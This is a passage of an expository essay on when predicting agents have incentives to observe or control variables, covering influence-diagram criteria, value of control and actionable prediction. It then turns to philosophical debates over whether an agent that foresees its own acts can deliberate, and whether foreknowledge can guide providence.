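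Information about the designer wouldn't improve the program's forecast, since the program already has the firmware details, but a more skilful designer would have made a better tracker. Dirty gym clothes are a sign of exercise, but dirtying them won't make anyone fitter.

The last column applies the control test to a program that predicts the user's activity perfectly. The program has no use for the step count, so it has nothing to gain from a better tracker or a better designer. Perfect prediction removes this program's reasons to control things for information, but it could still gain from making the user more active, because activity directly affects fitness.

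A variable can be worth controlling even if the agent cannot control it. For example, Everitt and colleagues remark that we may wish gravity were weaker. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) objected that their 2019 definition therefore overstated what agents have an incentive to do. The 2021 paper adds a narrower test that requires a chain of arrows from the decision through the variable to a utility. Physical activity fails this test because no arrow leads from the recommended calories to the user's activity.

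These tests don't measure how large an incentive is. They also require someone to know which way the arrows point, and finding that out may take an experiment like the one with the switches.

### Several decisions and a poor memory

van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, extended the observation test to agents that make several decisions. Deleting one useless arrow into a decision may make another useless, so the procedure deletes them one at a time until none is left. The order makes no difference. Observing a chance event can be valuable for a decision only if its arrow to that decision survives, and any surviving arrow is valuable for some probabilities and utilities.

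The proof requires the diagram to be "soluble", which roughly means that the agent can find the best rule for each decision without knowing what rules it followed earlier. An agent that remembers all its past observations and decisions meets this condition.

A forgetful agent may benefit from observing her own past action. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) describes a case that can be illustrated with a coin and a card. An agent sees how the coin lands, then places the card face up or face down, which has no effect on her payoff. She then forgets how the coin landed and has to call it, winning 1 unit if she is right. If she can see the card when she calls, she can use it as a note to herself and win every time, rather than half the time. Seeing the card is therefore worth 0.5 units on average, although it shows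 her only what she did. It remained an open question whether an existing test for such cases is complete.

### Clairvoyants and wizards

Decision analysts who explain the value of information with a clairvoyant explain the value of control with a wizard, who can change a variable instead of foretelling it. Shachter and Heckerman, in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, compare three measures that are easy to confuse:

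- The value of "do" is the most you should pay to fix a variable at its best value.
- The value of control is the most you should pay to choose how the variable depends on its causes.
- The value of revelation is how much better off you would be if you observed that the variable had its best value anyway.

They illustrate the difference between doing and revelation with income tax. Suppose Clara has a 90 per cent chance of keeping a job that pays 100 units, on which she would owe 30 in tax. If she loses the job, she will have no income and owe no tax. Her expected after-tax income is 0.9 × 70 = 63 units. A wizard who cancelled her tax would raise this to 90, so his help is worth 27 units. If a clairvoyant instead told her that she would pay no tax, she would know that she would lose her job, and her expected income would fall from 63 units to zero.

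Forecasts show the difference between "do" and control. Suppose a shopkeeper sees a forecast of demand before she orders her stock. If a wizard set the forecast to "high demand", his help would be worth nothing to her, because she would learn nothing from the forecast about how much customers would buy. But he could instead make the forecast depend more closely on demand. If he made it match demand perfectly, his help would be worth as much as a clairvoyant's.

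The three measures agree if the variable's causes affect what you care about only through the variable itself. If exposure to a disease can harm you only by infecting you, learning that you aren't infected is as good as having someone ensure that you aren't. Income tax is different because your income also directly affects how much you can spend.

Shachter and Heckerman stress that these calculations assume a direct intervention, one that affects other things only through the variable it targets. They recall a horror story in which a man wishes for wealth on a magical monkey's paw and gets it through the death of his son. The flood gate would have a similar defect if it saved the town by sending the water into a neighboring village.

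### Measuring in order to help

An agent that can't foresee everything has to decide what to find out. The fact that best predicts an outcome may be a poor guide to improving it. In *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction*, a paper from the 2024 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Liu, Barocas and colleagues quote an education researcher who said, "You don't improve things by predicting them better." They study this problem with a mathematical model.

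To put numbers on their simplest example, suppose a college has 1,600 students, who will return next year only if they have both enough time to study and a good grasp of calculus. Each student has a 75 per cent chance of having enough time and, independently, a 75 per cent chance of having a good grasp of calculus. On average, 900 students have both, 300 lack only time, 300 lack only calculus, and 100 lack both. Financial aid would give a student enough time by letting them cut back on paid work, and tutoring would give them a good grasp of calculus. The college gains 1 unit for each extra student who returns. It can learn one yes-or-no fact about each student and give each at most one kind of help.

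| What the college learns about each student | Correct forecasts of who returns | Net gain if help costs 0.3 per student | Net gain if help costs 0.5 per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the student will return | 100% | 90 | 0 |
| Whether the student has enough time | 81% | 180 | 100 |
| Whether calculus is the student's only obstacle | 75% | 210 | 150 |

A perfect forecast identifies the 700 students who will leave, but not what each of them needs. If the college tutors all 700 at a cost of 0.3 units each, it spends 210 units to keep 300 students, for a net gain of 90. If it learns which students are held back only by calculus, it can tutor just those 300 for 90 units, for a net gain of 210. Knowing who needs calculus help is therefore more useful than the perfect forecast, even though it predicts departures less accurately. If tutoring costs 0.5 units per student, the perfect forecast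 is worth nothing, because tutoring all 700 would cost more than the college would gain.

Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this result for outcomes that depend on several yes-or-no facts. If the agent can learn only one such fact, learning the outcome is the best choice for every penalty for acting only if a single act would secure a good outcome in every case. If no act would, some other fact is more useful whenever the penalty is smaller than the gain from a good outcome. The reliable flood gate works in every case because it stops the flood whatever caused it, so the forecaster needs to know only whether a flood is coming.

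The model assumes that the agent already knows how the outcome depends on its causes, but the college might have to find this out. The model also limits what the agent can learn. A predictor that foresaw each student's circumstances, as well as who would leave, would know whom to tutor if it also knew what tutoring would do.

### When a foreseer has a reason to act

An agent that has foreseen what will happen if it does nothing has an instrumental reason to do something else if three conditions hold:

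1. The outcome responds to an act that is available to the agent, so it would be different if the agent did the act.
2. The agent prefers the outcome that the act would bring about.
3. The gain is greater than the cost of the act, including any side effects.

An astronomer who foresees an eclipse has no reason to try to stop it, because she can't affect it. She may still have a reason to hand out protective glasses, because they can prevent eye damage. A football fan who foresees that her team will win has no reason to interfere with the match. The flood forecaster has no reason to spend 60 units closing the gate if evacuating would cost only 50.

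Greater accuracy doesn't weaken these reasons, and it can create them. Suppose nobody can leave the river town and closing the gate costs 600 units, so that closing it is worthwhile only if the probability of a flood is above 0.6. A forecaster should leave the gate open if she thinks a flood is as likely as not, and close it if she is certain that one is coming. This assumes that she can still choose, which may seem doubtful if she has already foreseen what she will do.

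Acting can also give her a new reason to observe. Suppose people can leave again, a flood is certain if she does nothing, and closing the gate is free but works only nine times in ten. If she closes it and can't check whether it held, keeping people in town has an expected loss of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 units. Evacuating loses only 50, so she would still evacuate, and the gate is worth nothing to her. If she can look at the river after closing the gate, she has to evacuate only one time in ten, and her expected loss falls to 5 units. Closing the gate and then looking saves her 45 units, although neither step would save anything alone.

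## Whether an agent that foresees its own acts can still decide

The flood forecaster's gate is useful to her only if she can still choose whether to close it. A complete forecast of tomorrow in the river town would include what she does at the gate, so she would know what she was going to do before she had considered what to do. Several philosophers think that an agent in this position can't choose at all. Most of them have had God in mind, because traditional theology holds that God is omniscient and so knows every truth, including what God will do. Much of what they say applies to any agent that foresees everything it does.

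### Deliberating, deciding and acting on purpose

Hunt (1992), in *Omniprescient Agency*, separates three principles:

1. One cannot deliberate over what one already knows is going to happen.
2. One cannot make a decision about what one already knows is going to happen.
3. One cannot intentionally do, or refrain from doing, what one already knows is going to happen.

The knowledge has to be conscious and come before the deliberation, decision or intention. Someone who has forgotten what she foresaw can deliberate as usual.

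An all-knowing agent could still be an agent even if it could not deliberate. Descartes thought that an agent who always saw clearly what was true and good would have no need to deliberate, and an experienced driver brakes for a child without weighing up the options. An all-knowing agent might not need to make decisions either, if its plans had always been in place. But if it could do nothing intentionally, it would not be an agent, even if it had large effects on the world, as a river does. This is why Hunt concentrates on the principle about intentional action.

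A still stronger principle, that you cannot even do what you know you will do, is false. For example, you know that you will blink in the next hour, and knowing this does not stop you from blinking.

### Intending and the open future

Hunt was responding to the philosopher Tomis Kapitan. Kapitan (1984), in *Can God Make Up His Mind?*, had discussed Richard La Croix's claim that a being with eternal foreknowledge of everything could not make decisions, have free will or act except from necessity. By 1991 Kapitan had an argument about intention. Without its references to God, Hunt's reconstruction of it goes like this:

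1. An agent acts intentionally only if it acquires an intention at some time.
2. It can acquire an intention to do something only if it regards doing that thing as an open alternative.
3. It can regard doing that thing as open only if it does not know whether it will do it.
4. So an agent that knows everything it will do cannot act intentionally.

Kapitan links intention to openness through what he calls a principle of least effort. Before someone intends to take an umbrella, she assumes that trying could succeed, that trying is necessary, and that it isn't yet settled whether she will try. She would not intend to take it if she believed that it was welded to the rack, or that a servant would carry it over her anyway. Kapitan illustrates a settled question with Nathan, who for moral reasons has ruled out drinking whiskey and no longer considers it an open alternative.

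Kapitan (1994), in *The Incompatibility of Omniscience and Intentional Action*, adds that a sense of an open future requires "an acknowledged ignorance about what the future holds". Otherwise the outcome would look either guaranteed or impossible. It is enough that the agent takes the future to be open, even if it isn't.

### From "it will happen" to "it is inevitable"

Hunt denies both that agency requires an agent to acquire intentions and that openness requires ignorance.

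Hunt argues that taking an umbrella is intentional when it depends on the right beliefs, desires and plans, such as believing that it is raining and wanting to go out and buy a present. A man who takes the umbrella because its handle has caught in his pocket doesn't take it intentionally. When an intention began seems irrelevant. Hunt draws on William Alston, who thought of an intention in terms of its function in a mind, just as a loudspeaker is whatever turns electronic signals into sound. An eternal God could therefore always have had all its intentions, in which case it would never have known what it was going to do before intending to do it.

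This reply doesn't help a predictor that came into existence recently. The flood forecaster hasn't always intended to close a gate, so she has to rely on Hunt's other denial.

Hunt asks us to consider a teacher who has decided to fail a student but hasn't yet done so. The teacher believes that he will fail the student, that he will do it only if he keeps to his decision, and that he could still change his mind. These beliefs are consistent. Hunt suspects that people think otherwise because they slide from "it will happen" to "it is inevitable". He compares this with an argument against taking precautions during the 1940 bombing of London, which is the ancient idle argument with bombs in place of illness. Applied to the forecaster, the mistake looks like this:

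- Necessarily, if she knows that she will close the gate, she will close it.
- She knows that she will close the gate.
- So, necessarily, she will close the gate.

It follows only that she will close it, not that she must. If this reasoning showed that she must, it would also show that no bachelor can marry, since bachelors are necessarily unmarried.

The teacher has already decided, so Hunt also needs a case in which someone knows what he will intend before he intends it. He borrows one from Alvin Goldman. A man finds a book about his own life whose predictions always come true, and it ends by predicting that he will kill himself in five years. The man comes to believe this prediction, but he does not yet intend to kill himself, because his life is going well. He will form the intention only after his life gets much worse.

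The story shows that a person can believe he will intend to do something without yet intending to do it. It is less clear what happens if the man still remembers the prediction when the five years end. Kapitan could say that the man would then be waiting to find himself with an intention, not forming one. Hunt can answer that the man would act because of what had happened to him, and that remembering the book would not remove those reasons.

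### Beliefs about the past

Kapitan and Hunt also disagree about which beliefs can rule out an option. For Kapitan, an act is open to an agent only if the agent's beliefs, taken together, imply neither that it will do the act nor that it won't. By this test, nothing is open to an omniscient agent. Hunt would count only beliefs about the past, because nobody can change the past or what follows from it. Beliefs about the future don't limit the agent in this way. An agent's belief that it will do something trivially implies that it will, because that is the belief's content.

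Kapitan (1994) replied that God's earlier knowledge is itself part of the past, so if God knew yesterday what God would do tomorrow, tomorrow's act follows from a fact about yesterday. Hunt (1996), in *The Compatibility of Omniscience and Intentional Action*, calls this a considerable advance but thinks it needs a correction. "I drank schnapps on 1 May 1994" is a hard fact about the past because it is true whatever happens later, but adding "for the last time" makes it a soft fact, since another glass would make it false. Whether a belief about tomorrow amounted to knowledge also depends on what happens tomorrow, so Kapitan should have said that God *believed* the act would happen. That God held this belief looks like a hard fact, and if God is infallible, the act follows from it.

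Some philosophers, following the medieval thinker William of Ockham, hold that even an infallible being's past beliefs are soft facts. Hunt concludes that Kapitan's argument now depends on the unresolved debate over whether divine foreknowledge rules out free will.

Kapitan had also argued that agents must acquire their intentions, because intending settles the mind and only an unsettled mind can be settled. Hunt replied that this describes deciding. In his example, he decided two hours ago to phone his mother this evening, and since then he has simply intended to. Kapitan had argued too that an intention to help a particular person requires information that an agent has to acquire by interacting with the world. Hunt answered that "acquire" can describe dependence without change over time, as when gold acquires its malleability from its atomic structure. In *Acting and the Open Future* (1997),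 Kapitan kept to his view and concluded that an omniscient being would be "omni-impotent".

Hunt seems right that a belief about the future does not by itself make an act unavoidable. But whether an act passes his own test can depend on the evidence used to predict it. Suppose the forecaster infers from the laws of nature and the present state of her brain that she will close the gate. If those facts guarantee it, her act follows from hard facts about the past, and Hunt accepts that an agent might rightly regard such an act as unavoidable. She would then need a different defence, like Chrysippus's reply to the idle argument, that the causes work through her decision and the gate would stay open if she decided to leave it open. If the evidence makes her act only very probable, the act passes Hunt's test without that defence.

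### Choices that reasons leave unsettled

An agent that always does what its reasons favour could foresee many of its acts by working out what those reasons are. That method fails if the reasons don't settle the matter, for example when one job offers better pay and another is closer to friends. E. J. Coffman uses the term "serious deliberation" for trying to choose between incompatible courses of action once you know that your reasons conclusively favour none of them.

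Coffman's *Omniprescience and serious deliberation* examines an argument, derived from Kapitan's, that an agent who always consciously and confidently believes every truth cannot decide what to do. Coffman considers it the most promising argument of its kind and thinks it should disturb many traditional theists. His main objection is that the argument assumes such complete knowledge is incompatible with freedom, and a defender of foreknowledge need not accept that assumption. He says this objection only superficially resembles Hunt's reply to Kapitan.

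Pendergraft (2014), in *Against deliberation restrictions*, argues that God never needs to deliberate, and that anyone could deliberate while already knowing the result of that deliberation. A pupil who has seen the answer at the back of a textbook can still work through the problem. But she has one less reason to do so, and a critic can ask what reason an omniscient agent would have left.

### Could a perfectly rational agent know everything?

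Baker, in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, accepts Hunt's complaint that Kapitan had not justified the move from "I will do it" to "I can't avoid doing it", and tries to supply the justification. His target is a theory of reasons that Michael Smith and others have defended. It holds that what you have most reason to do is whatever a perfectly rational and omniscient version of you would do or advise. Baker argues that no such agent could exist:

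1. If a perfectly rational agent knows that she will do something, she cannot deliberate about whether to do it.
2. Every perfectly rational agent can deliberate about some possible act.
3. An omniscient agent knows, of every possible act, whether she will do it.
4. So a perfectly rational, omniscient agent is impossible.

Baker then revises the claim that knowledge rules out deliberation. People often know what they will do because they have deliberated. For example, someone may know how she will vote because she has thought about the candidates. Baker calls this deliberative knowledge. Non-deliberative knowledge comes from any other source, such as a brain scan, an oracle or a record of past behaviour. Only non-deliberative knowledge seems to make deliberation pointless. Suppose you have decided to mow the lawn and an infallible oracle then tells you that you will. You now know it in both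 ways, but thinking further about whether to do it seems pointless.

Ordinary knowledge also leaves room for error. Someone may know from experience that he won't finish a paper without a firm deadline. He should still think about whether to finish it, because this might be the time he shows some backbone. Baker therefore replaces knowledge with certainty:

- An agent who is non-deliberatively certain that she will do something cannot rationally deliberate about whether to do it.
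- An omniscient agent is non-deliberatively certain, of every possible act, whether she will do it.

His conclusion still follows if every perfectly rational agent must be able to deliberate about something.

### The case for fatalism

So far Baker has relied on the intuition that deliberating would be pointless. Hunt had warned that such intuitions may come from fatalist confusion, so Baker tries to prove that a perfectly rational, omniscient agent would have to reason like a fatalist. He calls something unavoidable for an agent at a given time if, holding the past fixed, it is true in every future she has the power to bring about from then on.

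Suppose that the flood forecaster is such an agent and that she will intentionally close the gate. Then:

1. She will decide to close it. Since she is omniscient, she believes that she will close it and that she will do so only if she decides to.
2. It is unavoidable that she has these beliefs. They are certainties, so no further thought or evidence could rationally change them, and she can't change a belief at will.
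3. It is unavoidable that, if she has these beliefs, she does not decide to leave the gate open. That combination would be incoherent, and a perfectly rational mind cannot be incoherent in this way.
4. It is therefore unavoidable that she does not decide to leave the gate open.
5. If she can't decide to leave it open, it could stay open only by luck. But she is going to close it, so luck won't keep it open.
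6. It is therefore unavoidable that she closes the gate.

Baker has derived *p* → □*p*, where *p* means that the agent does some intentional act and □*p* means that *p* is unavoidable for her. Hunt said a rational agent would have no reason to make this inference. Baker answers that it is valid for this particular agent because her beliefs limit what she can decide.

The claim that her beliefs are unavoidable seems the most doubtful. Suppose she learnt what she would do from an oracle that perceives the future. If she had been going to leave the gate open, the oracle would have perceived that, and she would have been certain that she would leave it open. She can't revise her belief now, but it may still depend on what she goes on to do. Baker's definition excludes this by holding her past beliefs fixed. An Ockhamist would say that an infallible belief about the future isn't the sort of fact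 we may hold fixed, so Baker's argument is open to the same dispute as Kapitan's. The argument is stronger when applied to a predictor that infers its own acts from present causes, because it would have inferred something different only if those causes had been different.

A critic might also say that deciding against one's certain beliefs is irrational but possible. Baker replies that our attitudes become coherent mostly through automatic processes. An agent could have incoherent attitudes only if she had some flaw, such as a tendency to panic or think wishfully, and then she would not be perfectly rational. This reply works for the agent he describes, but it doesn't cover predictors with ordinary human flaws.

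In a footnote to his 1992 paper, Hunt imagines believing that a doctor who controls his brain will make him donate to Amnesty International. He might still intend to donate because he values taking part. This suggests that intending an act can have a point even when the outcome doesn't depend on the intention. It doesn't show that he could deliberate about whether to donate, since he would already know that he was going to.

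### Does perfect rationality require deliberation?

An agent whose desires were always in order might never need to deliberate. Baker discusses Peter Railton's view that deliberation is a backup, correcting our unreflective tendencies when they go wrong. Baker replies that an agent with this backup is more securely rational than one without it. He also argues that theories like Smith's need deliberation, because they rely on desires that survive fully informed self-criticism, or on an agent who would correct herself if she went wrong.

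Baker concedes that some other theories of ideal agency could drop the requirement. A predictor can drop it too, since it doesn't have to claim perfect rationality, and the example of the experienced driver shows that acting for good reasons doesn't always require deliberation.

The claim that an omniscient agent is certain of everything she knows looks safer. Since she knows she is omniscient, she can dismiss any contrary evidence as misleading. Baker adds that if she were less than fully certain, she would not know some long conjunctions. For example, if she had a credence of 0.999 in each of 1,000 independent truths, her credence that they were all true would be about 0.37.

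The forecaster at the gate might instead try to ignore what she knows about her own acts while she deliberates, as a teacher ignores a student's taste in music when marking an essay. Baker answers that ignoring information makes sense only if it is irrelevant or misleading. Smith's theory can't be used to identify which information is irrelevant to a choice without assuming the facts about reasons that it is supposed to explain. Baker allows that a less ambitious theory could identify it, and the forecaster could too. She needs to know the effects of her acts to choose between them, and the forecast that she will close the gate doesn't give her that knowledge.

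The agent might instead plan every act of her life before becoming omniscient. She would then have deliberated without omniscience, and she could no longer change a plan that turned out to be bad. Smith's theory requires advice from an agent who knew everything when she decided.

### Betting on your own choice

The philosopher Isaac Levi's slogan was "deliberation crowds out prediction." He and Wolfgang Spohn went further than Baker, claiming that a deliberating agent can't even assign probabilities to her options. Levi used this to criticise causal decision theory, which he thought required agents to predict their own acts.

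*Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz 2002) examines the betting argument against assigning credences to your own acts while deliberating. Many philosophers and statisticians link a credence to the odds at which someone would bet. On this view, if you would pay up to 70 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it rains, your credence in rain is 0.7. But if the bet is on your own act, you can win it by performing the act.

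Suppose going to the cinema is worth $5 more to Ann than staying at home. Someone offers her a bet that costs $90 and pays $100 if she goes. She should buy it and go, for a profit of $10. If the bet instead pays $100 when she stays at home, she should buy it and stay, since the $10 profit is more than the $5 she loses by missing the cinema. Her willingness to pay $90 for either bet would suggest a credence of at least 0.9 in going and at least 0.9 in staying, which can't both be right because the two probabilities should add up to 1.

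Spohn and Levi infer that Ann has no credence in either option while she deliberates. Critics such as the philosopher James Joyce think the fault lies in the measurement. A hot thermometer changes the temperature of a drop of water, but the drop had a temperature beforehand. Ann may know that she has gone to the cinema on nine of the last ten Fridays, which seems a good basis for a forecast even if a bet would undermine it.

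Spohn and Levi also argue that probabilities for one's own options would be useless in making a choice. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) quotes a reply that accepts much of this. According to the reply, "I am likely to do it, so I should do it" is always bad reasoning, but decision theory doesn't use it, because the probability of an act plays no part in calculating its expected utility. In the exam example, studying has an expected utility of 7 and not studying has one of 4, whether the student thinks he has a 5 per cent or a 95 per cent chance of studying. He can therefore have a credence about whether he will study without letting it affect his choice.

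Rabinowicz found the case for Levi's thesis unconvincing and argued that, even if the thesis were true, it would matter less for decision theory and game theory than its supporters claim. Levi disputed both points in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*.

In *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, Hájek (2016) also rejects the thesis and argues that it would damage the theory of probability its supporters rely on. The usual formula for the probability of passing given that one studies divides the probability of doing both by the probability of studying. If a deliberating student has no probability for studying, the formula gives no answer. Standard definitions of independence and rules for updating have similar problems. Katia Vavova replied that Hájek's argument does not address the most plausible version of the view, which she introduces as the claim that an agent shouldn't take predictions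 of her own choice into account while making it. On that reading, Ann could have a credence about going to the cinema but shouldn't use it as a reason to go.

Liu and Price think much of this dispute is about words. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* argues that Levi's slogan is true if we define credence through betting, as Frank Ramsey did, but false if we extend that definition slightly. Joyce holds that an agent who regards herself as free needn't base beliefs about her present choice on her earlier evidence about it. Liu and Price regard this as Levi's slogan in different terminology.

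They explain both views by what philosophers call transparency. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you look out of the window instead of examining your mind. Similarly, if Ann is still making up her mind and someone asks what she is going to do, she will normally answer by thinking about what to do. She can still predict her choice from her past Fridays, but then she is answering as an observer would.

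### Being 99.9 per cent sure

Baker's argument does not cover an agent that is 99.9 per cent sure of its own act, because such an agent can still change its beliefs. Suppose the forecaster has a credence of 0.999 that she will close the gate, but then finds herself deciding to leave it open. If that decision is 10,000 times as likely when she will leave the gate open as when she will close it, her credence that she will leave it open rises from 0.001 to about 0.91. She can therefore decide against her forecast and end up with coherent beliefs. Even a small chance that she will change her mind can make deliberating worthwhile if enough is at stake, just as a small error rate can make it worth looking at the river.

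Evidential decision theory also handles near-certainty more easily than certainty. If the student is 99.9 per cent sure that he will study, his credence that he won't study but will pass anyway is 0.0004. Dividing this by 0.001, his credence that he won't study, gives the same 40 per cent chance of passing without studying as before. If he is certain that he will study, the formula divides zero by zero, so an evidential theorist needs some other account of conditional probability. A causal theorist can still ask what would happen if he didn't study, and the answer may be a 40 per cent chance of passing.

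Levi and Spohn object to an agent assigning any probability to her own options, so replacing certainty with a lower probability doesn't meet their objection. Baker thinks that if an agent were certain that there was an objective 70 per cent chance of her doing something, it would still be unclear whether she could deliberate about it. The answer may depend on where the chance comes from. If a random device in her brain will settle what she does whatever she thinks, deliberation is as useless at 70 per cent as at 100. If the chance describes how her own deliberation is likely to end, she still has to deliberate to reach either outcome.

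The same is true if she foresees with certainty that she will deliberate and then close the gate. She can't learn what she will do by deliberating, but her deliberation may still cause her to do it. Baker credits this possibility to Erik Carlson and replies that it remains unclear how someone could rationally deliberate when she already knows her conclusion. Even if Baker is right, she could still close the gate because she wants to save the town, just as the experienced driver brakes because she wants to avoid hitting the child.

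## Whether foreknowledge can guide the acts it already includes

A flood forecaster's knowledge that she will close a gate gives her no reason to close it. But she may foresee other things, such as a storm in the hills, that might help her choose. Some philosophers deny that foreseeing such things could help an agent with complete foreknowledge, because the future that agent foresees already includes its choice.

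Philosophers of religion have debated this question most fully, in asking whether foreknowledge would help God govern the world. They mainly discuss simple foreknowledge, which Hunt (2009), in *The Providential Advantage of Divine Foreknowledge*, compares to seeing distant things. A God with simple foreknowledge sees everything that will happen, including what people will freely do, without inferring it from present causes. This God does not know what people would have done in other circumstances.

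Open theists hold that God has no such foresight of free acts and knows only how probable they are. In 2012 one of them, Dean Zimmerman, argued that simple foreknowledge would still be useful to God if it existed. Another open theist, Hasker (2024), replied in *Et Tu, Zimmerman?* that simple foreknowledge would leave God no better off than the God of open theism.

Little in this debate depends on theology. The arguments assume that foreknowledge is complete and never wrong, and that each part of it depends on the event foreseen. Someone who owned an oracle's book of everything that will happen would face the same difficulties.

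### All of the book or none of it

Hasker poses a dilemma. Suppose the owner of the book is deciding what to do tomorrow:

- If the whole book is available to her, her decision is already in it and she has nothing left to decide.
- If none of it is available to her, she can decide as usual, but the book doesn't help.

Someone who thinks that agents can deliberate about acts they foresee will say that such an agent still has a decision to make. But she has a problem, because the book's prediction that she will act does not give her a reason to act.

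In *Why Simple Foreknowledge Is Still Useless*, Hasker (2009) argues from the order of explanation. When an agent foresees a decision, the decision explains the foreknowledge, so it must come before the foreknowledge in that order. But a decision based on foreknowledge must come after it. So no decision can be based on foreknowledge that already includes it.

Hunt (2009), in *Contra Hasker*, answered with a parody. To be someone's father, John must be born before that person, and to be someone's son, he must be born after that person. It doesn't follow that no son can be a father, because "that person" is a different person in each case. "That foreknowledge" can likewise refer to different things, since a decision might be based on what the book reports about other people even though the book also reports the decision.

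### Choosing before your opponent does

Hunt's main example is a game of rock-paper-scissors between God and Satan. God has to choose first, but does so silently and reveals the choice only after Satan has declared his. A God with simple foreknowledge wins every round, while a player who guessed would win about one in three.

Suppose Satan is going to declare rock. The events happen in one order and explain each other in another:

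- Order in time: God foresees "rock", God chooses paper, Satan declares rock.
- Order of explanation: Satan declares rock, so God foresees "rock", so God chooses paper.

God also foresees choosing paper, but that knowledge plays no part in the choice. Neither does God's knowledge that the angels will celebrate afterwards, because they will celebrate only if God wins.

The open theist John Sanders compared foreknowledge to a tape of the future, which God plays to a certain point, stops to add an act, and then resumes. Hunt points out that this God would reach the moment of choosing before seeing what Satan does, and would have to guess. To benefit from the tape, God has to fast-forward to Satan's move and then go back.

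Sanders has since defended the case against such uses in *Simple Foreknowledge is Useless for Providence*. In one of his examples, God foresees that the Babylonians will destroy Jerusalem in 587 BCE. God can't use this knowledge to have the prophet Jeremiah warn the people so that they repent and God spares the city. If God spared it, there would have been no destruction to foresee.

Hunt (1993), in *Prescience and Providence*, accepts that foresight cannot make the future different from what it will be, but replies that nobody can do this without foresight either. Foresight is useful if it makes the future better than it would otherwise have been. In the rock-paper-scissors game, God prevents Satan's victory without foreseeing it, because God foresees only Satan's move. Hunt gives a similar example in which God foresees that a game show contestant will choose the third door, and arranges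 for the prize to be behind it.

Sanders also asks how God could choose which parts of the future to look at without first seeing all of it. If God knows enough to leave some events out, God seems to know about them already, and if God leaves them out by chance, the benefit is a matter of luck. Hunt (1993), in *Divine Providence and Simple Foreknowledge*, suggests that God first makes conditional decisions of the form "if this happens, I will do that", and then finds out which conditions hold. The decisions determine what God needs to look up, much as a forecaster can decide to read a gauge without knowing what it shows. However, the forecaster also has to know that the reading won't depend on how she uses it.

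### A lottery ticket and two temptations

Hunt shows what goes wrong otherwise with the example of Osmo, a character from the philosopher Richard Taylor. Osmo owns a book that accurately foretells his life. In Hunt's version, Osmo reads that on 8 May he will find a winning lottery ticket at the corner of 7th and Elm on his way to work. He has never taken that route, but he takes it because of what he has read and finds the ticket.

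Osmo takes the route because of his belief, has the belief because he will find the ticket, and will find the ticket because he takes the route. Under Hunt's "Metaphysical Principle", a decision cannot depend on a belief that depends on a future event that depends on that same decision, so this circle would be impossible. The philosopher David Lewis thought such circles were possible, though inexplicable, and Hunt has some sympathy with this view. But Hunt and Zimmerman both try to show that foreknowledge can be useful even if the principle is true.

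In Zimmerman's variation on the Garden of Eden story, as Hasker retells it, Adam and Eve face separate temptations at the same instant, far apart in the garden. Before choosing which fruit to offer Eve, God would like to know how Adam will respond. Adam's response doesn't depend on Eve's fruit, so God can look ahead to it without creating a circle. God could equally look ahead to Eve's response before choosing Adam's fruit.

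God can't do both. To see why, suppose that each of them will yield to a fig and refuse an apple, and that God adopts these rules:

- Eve gets a fig if Adam refuses, and an apple if he yields.
- Adam gets a fig if Eve yields, and an apple if she refuses.

If Adam yields, Eve gets an apple and refuses it, so Adam gets an apple and refuses too. If Adam refuses, Eve gets a fig and yields, so Adam gets a fig and yields too. Each assumption about Adam leads to its opposite, so no possible history fits the rules. If God instead gives each of them a fig when the other yields and an apple when the other refuses, two histories fit, one in which both yield and one in which both refuse, and nothing explains why one happens instead of the other.

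### The weather at Dunkirk

In May 1940 German troops encircled a British and French force at Dunkirk. Calm seas and heavy fog helped the Allies evacuate far more men than anyone expected, and many people thought God had arranged the weather. If God did this with simple foreknowledge, God foresaw the encirclement and began preparing the weather beforehand.

Hasker objected that changing the weather in advance would have changed how troops moved, where sentries looked and when planes returned. This would have changed the encirclement that God was responding to, so God's decision would have depended on an event that itself depended on that decision.

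Hunt made two replies. The first was that God acts because the Allies are encircled, and doesn't need the details of how it happens. The second was to choose a different intervention, such as making a consignment of sausages spoil faster. German troops eat them on the eve of the evacuation, and food poisoning grounds the Luftwaffe the next morning. The troops fall ill only after the encirclement, so spoiling the sausages doesn't seem to affect whether the Allies are encircled.

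Pruss (2007), in *Prophecy Without Middle Knowledge*, considers a harder case, in which the act is directed at the person whose choice God foresees. In the Gospel of Matthew, Jesus tells Peter that Peter will deny him three times before the cock crows. Pruss treats this as God speaking to Peter. God speaks because of a belief that depends on Peter's future denial. But hearing the prophecy helps shape Peter's state of mind when he chooses, so the denial seems to depend on the prophecy.

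Pruss tries to avoid the circle with what he calls relevant similarity principles. According to one of them, differences an agent can't detect don't affect what he freely chooses. If Peter has forgotten the prophecy by the time people question him, his situation seems the same to him as if he had never heard it. God can therefore infer from the foreseen denial that Peter would deny Jesus whether or not he had heard the prophecy, and can base the prophecy on that.

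Hasker doubts the principle, because what Peter heard could have changed his brain in ways that affect his choice without his noticing. Peter remembers the prophecy straight after the denial, so it must have left some trace. Hasker also argues that the circle remains even if the principle is true, because God foresees the particular event of Peter's denial in all its detail, and some of that detail results from the prophecy.

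### Small influences that spread everywhere

In *Et Tu, Zimmerman?*, Hasker turns this thought into a general argument. He first extends Hunt's principle from decisions and beliefs to events of every kind. In his version, no event that might not have happened can depend on a later event that itself depends on the earlier one.

Hasker then argues that acts are almost never isolated from later events. A spoiling sausage gives off heat and a few molecules of gas, some of which may reach the region where the encirclement takes place. Nothing guarantees that they won't, and Hasker thinks a guarantee is necessary because avoiding a contradiction can't depend on luck. The only sure guarantee is for the act to lie outside the event's past light cone, so that not even light could travel from the act to the event in time. Light could cross the width of the Earth in less than a twentieth of a second,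 so a foreseer on Earth could safely use her foresight only that far ahead.

Hasker argues that even a tiny influence matters by adopting the philosopher David Alexander's principle that an event couldn't have had a different causal history. Under this principle, if the sausages had not spoiled, and this had changed the history of the encirclement even slightly, a different encirclement would have happened instead.

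The dispute depends on whether we ask about the fact on which the foreseer acts or about the particular event she sees:

| Foreseen event | Decision based on it | Does the decision affect whether the event happens? | Does it affect the details? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osmo finds the ticket | Taking the new route | Yes | Yes |
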